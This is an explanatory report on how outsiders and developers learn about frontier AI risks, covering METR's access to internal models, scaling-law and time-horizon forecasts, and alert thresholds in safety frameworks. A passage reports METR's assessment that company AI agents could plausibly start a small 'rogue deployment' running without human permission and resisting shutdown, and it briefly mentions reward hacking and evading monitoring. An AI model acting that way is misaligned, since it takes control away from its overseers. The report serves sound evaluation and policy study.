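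Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of the answers confidential. News of a large training run could push rivals to speed up, and details of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They acknowledge that a company could still understate the danger if nobody outside can check its answers.

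### What METR could see, and on what terms

METR had more access to the companies than earlier evaluators did. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored the models and how fast the models were improving.

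METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected a robust rogue deployment to become substantially more plausible within months.

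The companies could not veto the report, but each could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it stated that there were no such redactions except those noted in the text. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft for information, then made minor edits in response to their comments.

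A company could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information. Four companies took part to the end, and readers cannot tell whether any others withdrew. If companies with alarming results are more likely to withdraw, those that remain will look safer than the industry as a whole.

METR acknowledges that depending on the companies' goodwill affected what it reported. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though these would have been useful to someone deciding which company's models need watching most closely. According to METR's website, the companies also give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they meter use.

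The autumn study at Anthropic had different terms. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but stood by the decision. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it implies that outsiders are least likely to see the evidence that best explains a dangerous acceleration.

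METR did publish one disagreement with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but after reading the private version of the report, it thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, so even with METR's inside access, the public waited 113 days for a second opinion.

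### How far internal models are ahead

The gap between internal and public models depends on what counts as public. Anthropic staff were already using Mythos Preview during METR's spring study. Anthropic published detailed test results for the model before releasing it, and those results had been public for six weeks when METR's report came out on 19 May. At Anthropic, at least, the gap between the models staff used and the models outsiders could read about was probably much smaller in May than in March.

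Other evidence from the spring suggests that the gap between internal and public models was modest. METR used tests of public models to help judge the internal ones, which would have made little sense if their capabilities had been very different. It found that agents could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth.

By November, Mills was citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who described unreleased models as "far more powerful" than anything the companies had released. Many employees doubted that these models could ever be released safely, and some wanted their companies to stop training new ones. Neither company disputed this gap in capability in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic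 said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

All these sources were anonymous, and both companies had commercial reasons to sound impressive. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) had conceded in September that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate". It also reported that critics believed the companies were hyping their products to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation.

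The companies' own figures now support part of this account. In November OpenAI published its models' pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the chart shows a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to the next internal model. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), remarking that labs rarely share such data. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. 机器之心 reported that the November model did much better than Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, on both loss and a combined measure of capability.

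Loss alone is a poor measure of the gap because it leaves out what a model learns in post-training, so the combined score is better evidence. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's curve barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

The spring and autumn findings don't necessarily conflict. Fable 5.2 went on sale on 9 November, so Anthropic seems to have had a clearly stronger model within weeks of releasing it. That is a large gap in ability for such a short time, as one would expect when progress speeds up. At 1.9 times the old rate, a six-week head start contains as much progress as about 11 weeks did before (6 × 1.9 ≈ 11).

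Outsiders who see only public models may also misjudge how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Adding the internal models rules out that explanation and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. However, when METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The evidence for a faster pace is good, but it comes mainly from one company.

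### Why it matters who holds the knowledge

Tobacco companies are the best-known example of an industry that kept research on the dangers of its products to itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, looks for lessons about AI in the history of consumer products and energy. It concludes that AI regulation should draw on the industry's expertise, but independent parties must be able to verify the industry's safety claims. It therefore recommends outside evaluations, published information and protection for whistleblowers.

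The comparison with tobacco fits AI only in part. Cigarette makers denied the danger of their products for decades, whereas people at the leading AI companies talk constantly about the dangers of AI. But they hold back the evidence, and without it a health ministry can't tell a serious warning from a sales pitch.

Some critics object mainly to the timing of disclosure. In Transformer's May 2025 piece *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that companies should disclose a new capability when they notice it, so that the public has more time to prepare.

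Secrecy could also make it harder for companies to slow down together. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits, so each may prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In one version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag.

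Suppose g is 0.5, both firms have kept to that speed, and one secretly starts to race. If the lag is six months, it gains (1 − 0.5) × 6 = 3 months' worth of full-speed development before its rival can respond, compared with half a month's worth if the lag is one month. A longer lag therefore makes racing more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model creates no risk until its release, but internal models have already caused accidents. That risk might deter some firms from racing, but it would make secret racing more dangerous when it happened.

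### What developers do not know

Developers rarely see what intelligence agencies know about their users. A strange question about ventilation systems might look harmless to a developer and alarming to an agency following the person who asked it. Developers also know little about one another's unreleased models. A company that believes it has a six-month lead may therefore promise defenders six months to prepare when a rival will release something similar in two months.

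Developers don't fully know what their own models can do either. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes giving models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. The groundbreaking results began only with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but writes of them, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. That improvement of 0.06 to 0.08 is about the same as the 0.08 improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. According to Pachocki, equal improvements may also bring larger gains in ability as the loss approaches its unknown minimum. Developers can use the loss to predict that new abilities are probably coming, but not whether those abilities will be in mathematical proof or cyberattacks.

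Ordinary tests measure particular skills, but only up to a limit. If a model solves 12 of 50 problems, the developer learns roughly where its ability ends, but if it solves all 50, the developer learns only that it is at least that good. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that this problem is becoming common. The problem matters because companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its abilities, and so its risks, stay below some level.

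Once developers publish a model's weights, they can see almost nothing of how it is used. Anyone can run it on their own computers, where the developer has no record of the requests and can't close an account. Researchers value open-weight models because they can modify and study them more freely than closed ones, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, explained in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Attackers can use the same freedom to remove the safeguards or train the model further on a dangerous task, and the developer may first hear of the result from a victim.

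## Forecasting when a capability will arrive

A maintainer who needs twelve weeks to write and install patches may have to start before any model can find the flaws, and so needs a forecast of when one will. Forecasting methods differ in how much private data they need. Scaling laws require records of a developer's own training runs, while trends in published test scores require no private data. Each method estimates when some company will first have a capability, but attackers may get it later.

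### Scaling laws

In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, showed that pre-training loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power. A common form of the curve is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is the number of computing operations in the training run. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, because no model can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants that the forecaster fits to data.

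To make a forecast, a developer trains a series of small models with increasing amounts of computing power, fits the curve to their losses and extends it to the planned model. In the 2020 work, α was about 0.05 for computing power. At that value, using ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible part of the loss, L − E, by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, and using ten thousand times as much multiplies it by 0.89⁴ ≈ 0.63. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

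The curve holds only for a given way of training. If researchers find a better one, models will reach a given loss sooner than the old curve predicts. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms, not just more computing, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs grow little.

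Predicting what a model will be able to do is harder than predicting its loss. If an attack takes 50 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes about 8%, and at 99% about 61%. Someone who tested only whole attacks would see almost no success and then a sudden leap, even though the model's reliability on each step improved gradually.

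Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent leaps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the curves look much smoother when researchers give partial credit. A forecaster can therefore record how many steps of a task each model completes and extend that trend. The threat to a hospital still rises suddenly, because an intruder who completes 49 of the 50 steps in an attack does not get in.

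OpenAI was able to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. But it also described a reasoning test on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Further training of a smaller model

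Sometimes the small models all score zero, or no better than guessing, so there is no trend to extend. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed a way round this. They took models too weak to do a task and trained them further on examples of it. The more examples they used, the weaker a model could be and still do the task afterwards. They fitted a curve to this relationship and extended it back towards zero examples to estimate how strong a model must be to do the task without the extra training.

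In some cases this method correctly predicted that an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing. A developer that quadruples its computing with each new model would then get warning one model ahead. But if most of a developer's gains come from better algorithms, a fourfold difference in computing is a poor guide to when the ability will arrive.

The method requires a copy of the weights, so outsiders can apply it only to open-weight models or with a developer's help. Training a model on examples of cyberattacks or laboratory protocols also makes it more dangerous, so a developer would want to protect the trained model at least as well as its best one. Even without a forecast, the result shows what someone who stole the weights and had some training data could do immediately.

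### Rare outputs at full scale

Some dangerous behaviors are already within a model's ability but occur so rarely that no test of reasonable size finds them. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a million, a developer that tests 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. By the time customers have sent 100 million requests, the model will have given about 100 harmful answers.

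Counting failures in a small test is a weak guide to how many will occur at a larger scale. By a standard statistical rule, if a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A model that handles 1,000 test requests without failing could still fail 300,000 times in 100 million.

In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published a method that gets more information from the same tests. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request, even if the model never gave one, and then examined how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of requests. They modeled this growth by writing the highest probability as 10^−k, where k shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests rises tenfold.

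In a made-up example, the worst of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁶ probability. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, which is multiplication by 0.75. If each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by 0.75 again, it should be 4.5 at 10,000 requests, about 3.4 at 100,000 and about 2.5 at a million. The worst of a million requests would then produce the harmful answer about 0.3% of the time, and a user who repeated that request a few hundred times would probably get the answer at least once.

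Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could hold for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. The main weakness is the assumption that real users make the same kinds of requests as the testers. An attacker searching for the worst request will find it much sooner than ordinary customers would by chance.

### Trends across public models

Outsiders mostly rely on published scores. Individual benchmarks are poorly suited to tracking a long trend, because models soon score close to 100% and researchers replace the test with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a person one second to research problems that take an expert eight hours, and timed skilled people on them. These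 times give all the tasks a common scale of difficulty.

METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures and reads off the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In simplified form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. With h = 16 hours and β = 1, the model succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks, 80% of 4-hour tasks and 10% of 144-hour tasks. An employer might care most about the 80% figure. An attacker who can try ten times without getting caught has about a 65% chance of completing at least one 144-hour task (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the attempts are independent, so the headline horizon can understate the danger.

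*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's horizon estimates for successive models. The estimates were 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR then put Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, about the most its tasks could measure.

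With a constant doubling time d, the wait until a model reaches a target horizon H is

wait = d × log₂(H / h)

In this example, H is 160 hours, or four working weeks, and the forecast starts from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Going from 16 to 160 hours takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings. The doubling time depends on which past period the forecaster extrapolates from. METR gave only a lower limit for Mythos Preview, so the last column shows the result if its true horizon was 32 hours.

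| Trend | Doubling time | 160 hours, starting from 16 | 160 hours, starting from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 | 3 months | 10 months (February 2027) | 7 months (November 2026) |
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 | 4.7 months | 16 months (July 2027) | 11 months (March 2027) |
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 23 months (March 2028) | 16 months (August 2027) |

The dates in the table span 16 months, and the earliest has already passed. A defender who needs a year to prepare can't plan around the middle dates.

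Even the shortest doubling time is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. If the 3-hour estimate for GPT-5 is right, the two limits imply doubling times of about 8 months and 1.3 months. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

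Others doubt that the horizon measures the right thing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer scores every task, that the tasks involve no other agents, and that few of them limit the model's resources or penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. Most of these objections apply to cyberattacks too, since a real network has defenders who respond, and a single careless step can give the intruder away. The horizon is reasonable evidence that software skills are improving quickly, but a developer would need tests closer to real attacks before telling a hospital when to expect such attacks.

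Forecasters can also predict scores on such tests directly. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used a future model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark scores. The benchmarks included Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Apollo made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning less or more work on the prompts and tools around the model. Defenders should plan around the high forecast, since attackers also improve their tools.

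Trends can also change suddenly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes came at about the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. An outsider extending the older trend could not have known this change was coming.

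### What the companies have published about perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' losses in late 2026, giving outsiders the best input to a scaling law. OpenAI's figures cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5.

Both companies express loss as perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, a word or piece of a word. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

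log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. OpenAI gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40% and the third model 47%. At a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, the probability would be about 50%.

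Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take about five to six months, compared with around three years at the old rate. The shorter forecast is tentative because it extends a trend based on less than a year of data.

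The figures may also be misleading. OpenAI measured them on a part of its own code that it had held back from training, and acknowledges that the sample is small. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not be corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, each is harder to guess and the newer model looks worse than it is, which would hide some of the progress made before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

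OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-running research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The cause matters for the forecast because gains from a new data centre may level off until the next one opens, while gains from AI that improves AI could keep accelerating. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pre-training, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

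OpenAI published the figures partly to propose common limits. Each developer would promise not to train a model below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but objects to relying on it as a limit.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which developers reward successful attempts at a task. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the comparison behind it, which sets each model's loss beside its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

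| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss barely moved from GPT-4o to o3, while the score rose by 22 points. Anthropic's best models had been gaining 13.6 points a year before Mythos Preview, and at that rate the same rise would have taken more than a year and a half. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Other evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 was weaker than its loss implied. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

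Kaplan also argues that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pre-training alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals nobody wanted. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability scores after post-training and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

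Pachocki concedes much of this. He lists as weaknesses advances outside pre-training, the difficulty of comparing companies that use different test data, and the unknown minimum that loss can reach. For early warning, the objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious, given how little OpenAI's loss moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Falling loss is a good reason to expect dangerous capabilities, but they could also arrive while loss stays flat.

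### How past forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well.

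| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
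| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The errors vary widely in size. Forecasts of the time horizon and revenue, which grow fairly steadily, predicted dates that were less than a year too late. The researchers' forecast for mathematics was 28 years too late. Todd did little better on that question, giving such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. Many dangerous capabilities will be more like the mathematics question than the revenue one, because defenders need to know whether a model can do a particular thing at all.

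Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate between the old and new ones. He also underestimated how quickly a low score rises when the trend is steady on a logarithmic scale. If a model scores 2% and the score doubles every six months, it reaches 32% in two years. A forecaster who saw the score rise from 2% to 4% and assumed it would keep gaining two points every six months would expect 10%.

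At least one projection appears to have been too fast. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated how long the horizon would become if it now doubled every month. Starting from an estimate of 87 hours, seven doublings gave 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work. The post warned that the doubling time was unlikely to stay constant, and a commenter pointed out that Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the trend from before Mythos. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of about 6 hours at 80% success by the end of the year was on track. Monthly doubling from the 3 hours reached in April would have given 192 hours by October.

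Todd's results come from one 18-month period in which AI sped up, so the forecasting errors are not independent. Anyone who missed the acceleration would have forecast too little progress on nearly every question, and the same people might forecast too much if progress levelled off. The results still support planning for early arrival, because a defender who prepares too soon usually loses less than one who prepares too late.

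The AI Futures Project, an outside forecasting group, has one of the better records. Todd notes that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers considered extreme when it came out. Even that scenario's revenue figure was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

On 10 November 2026 the group brought its forecasts forward sharply. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding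 up research at one company.

### Whether inside information helped

Inside information probably improved forecasts of how fast AI would progress, but there is little sign that it helped anyone predict which abilities would appear. The arrival of reasoning models is the clearest example of the improvement. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that results from an internal project in mid-2023 made OpenAI confident that it could scale up the training of these models. OpenAI released o1 about a year and a half later. Its staff therefore had good reason to expect the break in trend well before Epoch AI could measure it. In early 2025, nearly two years after the internal results, Todd was still unsure whether the break would last.

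The accuracy of company leaders is weaker evidence. They had seen unreleased models, but they also had commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, and when progress is rapid, such predictions come true even if the speaker has no special knowledge. The AI Futures Project, which is outside these companies, also forecast well.

METR's autumn visit to Anthropic is a better test, because the researchers' views changed once they had seen the data. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. After the visit, METR estimated a factor of about 2. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should have been less surprised, since company staff had been describing the acceleration publicly and Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in its Opus 5.5 system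 card six weeks earlier. But a forecaster could reasonably discount such statements until someone independent had checked them.

Nobody can yet say whether the later forecasts of shorter timelines are more accurate, because most of them concern 2027 and beyond. They also depend heavily on one company's scores. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would most want to see before assuming that the acceleration will continue.

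Insiders have been much less successful at predicting particular abilities. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, and he calls it "deeply surreal" to watch the solutions to open mathematical problems arrive one after another. A developer has to test its next model to find out whether it can break into a hospital network.

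## Testing early enough to leave a margin

A developer that tests only for a dangerous ability won't detect it until a model already has it. To have time to respond, the developer has to test for something that normally appears earlier and set the warning threshold low enough.

### From a threat to a test

The work starts with a specific threat, such as a criminal group using a model to shut down a hospital, and a list of the steps the attackers would have to complete. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), researchers studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven steps, from reconnaissance and building the malicious code to controlling the infected machines and achieving the attackers' goal. One or two specialists per attack estimated the cost of each step, and the researchers estimated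 how much of each step AI could take over.

A developer can use the costs of an attack to decide what to test. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $400,000 goes on writing the malicious code, $100,000 on reconnaissance and $20,000 on delivering the code by email. A model that does 90% of the coding and reconnaissance saves the attackers $450,000, whereas one that writes flawless emails saves at most $20,000. The developer should therefore put most of its testing effort into coding and reconnaissance.

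Next the developer looks for precursor capabilities, less dangerous abilities that normally appear before a dangerous one. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, recommends choosing tasks so basic to the dangerous ability that a model unable to do them very likely lacks that ability too. For example, a model should be able to find a known flaw in a small program before it can chain several unknown flaws into a break-in. Developers following the template also publish two scores for each danger. They are confident that a model scoring below the lower one does not yet have the dangerous ability, and the higher one is their best estimate of what a dangerous model would score.

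In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt that developers can rely on precursors. A dangerous ability might appear after its precursor but before the next scheduled test, or both might appear together after a breakthrough in training. Testing a model on the steps of an attack reduces this risk, because the model can't complete the attack without completing its steps. But the model could find a route to the same harm that the developer didn't list.

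### How far below the danger to set the alert

An alert threshold is a level of ability below the capability threshold, set so that models cross it first. Its distance from the capability threshold depends on how fast models improve and how long people take to respond.

Suppose ability, measured by METR's time horizon, doubles every D months. In the worst case, a model passes the alert threshold the day after a test. The developer finds out at the next test, and then needs time to analyse the result and put its response in place. The total delay is

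T = testing interval + analysis + response

During those T months, ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/D), so the highest safe setting is

alert threshold = capability threshold / 2^(T/D)

Suppose D is 3 months and the developer needs three months between tests, plus one month for analysis and two for the response. T is then 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 months, and the factor is 2^(6/3) = 4. A developer that considers a time horizon of 160 hours dangerous should therefore set its alert at 40 hours. The table gives the alert threshold for the same danger level under each of the three doubling times from the forecasts above.

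| Doubling time | T = 3 months | T = 6 months | T = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 119 hours | 88 hours | 49 hours |
| 4.7 months | 103 hours | 66 hours | 27 hours |
| 3 months | 80 hours | 40 hours | 10 hours |

Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, so a developer with the slowest response and the fastest progress would already have passed its alert level. It could only have shortened T or slowed its models' progress. If the response depends on outsiders, T must also include the time to reach them and the twelve weeks or so they need to patch.

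METR's template requires a new round of tests at least every six months, or sooner if a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The template also allows four weeks to confirm that security is adequate before development has to stop, so about seven months can pass between a test and a stop. If effective compute doubles every three months, it grows by a factor of 2^(7/3) ≈ 5 in that time, and the safety margin has to be at least that large.

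Developers can apply the formula to success rates by first converting them to odds, which are successes divided by failures. On METR's curve with β = 1, a model's odds on a given task are proportional to its time horizon. If a dangerous model would complete half of a set of attack tasks, its odds are 1. A model with a quarter of that time horizon has odds of 0.25, or a 20% success rate, so the alert belongs at 20%. The set has to be large enough to detect that rate. A model with a true success rate of 20% fails all of 10 independent tasks about 11% of the time, but all of 30 only about 0.1%.

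### Google's alert thresholds in practice

Google DeepMind (2024) promised in the first version of its safety framework to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to be warned before a model reached a critical level, its name for a capability threshold. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in its April version, requires a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and another if a later version is substantially more capable. Reaching one of its alert thresholds signals that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The formula rests on this idea, though the framework gives no figure for the margin. If progress is using up the margin, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

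When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means stronger safeguards. If the model still seems far from the critical level, Google may instead reset the alert threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the new version of the framework an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgment, with little external accountability.

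Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in the first half of 2025, was the first model to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google confirmed that the model had not reached the critical level, and planned to test more often and work faster on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro also met the alert threshold in November. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of the 13 in a newer one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 3 Pro but still did not reach the critical level, according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

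In October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, according to the safety report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reports that Google initially gave the model only to trusted cyber defenders.

The cyber alert came more than a year before Google's stronger warning, a long lead time by the standards of this field. But an alert that stays on for several models in a row gives little information about how fast the danger is approaching. A second alert threshold, halfway to the critical level, would have helped. Partial credit on the newer challenges would also have helped, because a model that solves none of 13 could still have a true success rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence.

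Google's biology alert had a less reassuring history. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and Google at first could not rule out that the model was at the critical level, though later analysis showed that it was not. Gemini 3 Pro did better on some biology tests but did not reach the threshold, because Google had revised its framework to focus on expected harm in the real world. The new definition may well be better, but it makes the two results impossible to compare. An outsider who saw only that the newer model had not triggered the alert might conclude that the danger had receded.

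### How many tests, and where

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled how likely tests are to miss a model that crosses a threshold. They assume that danger lies on a single scale, that each test can detect a particular level of it, and that tests never give false alarms. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate r per unit of the scale, the probability that a model at level y has crossed a threshold y* without detection is

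P(missed) = e^(−r × (y − y*))

In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and models gain one level per time step. Sparse tests, with r = 0.5, have an e^(−2.5) ≈ 8% chance of missing the crossing. When they detect it, they are 1.5 steps late on average, compared with half a step for tests four times as sensitive.

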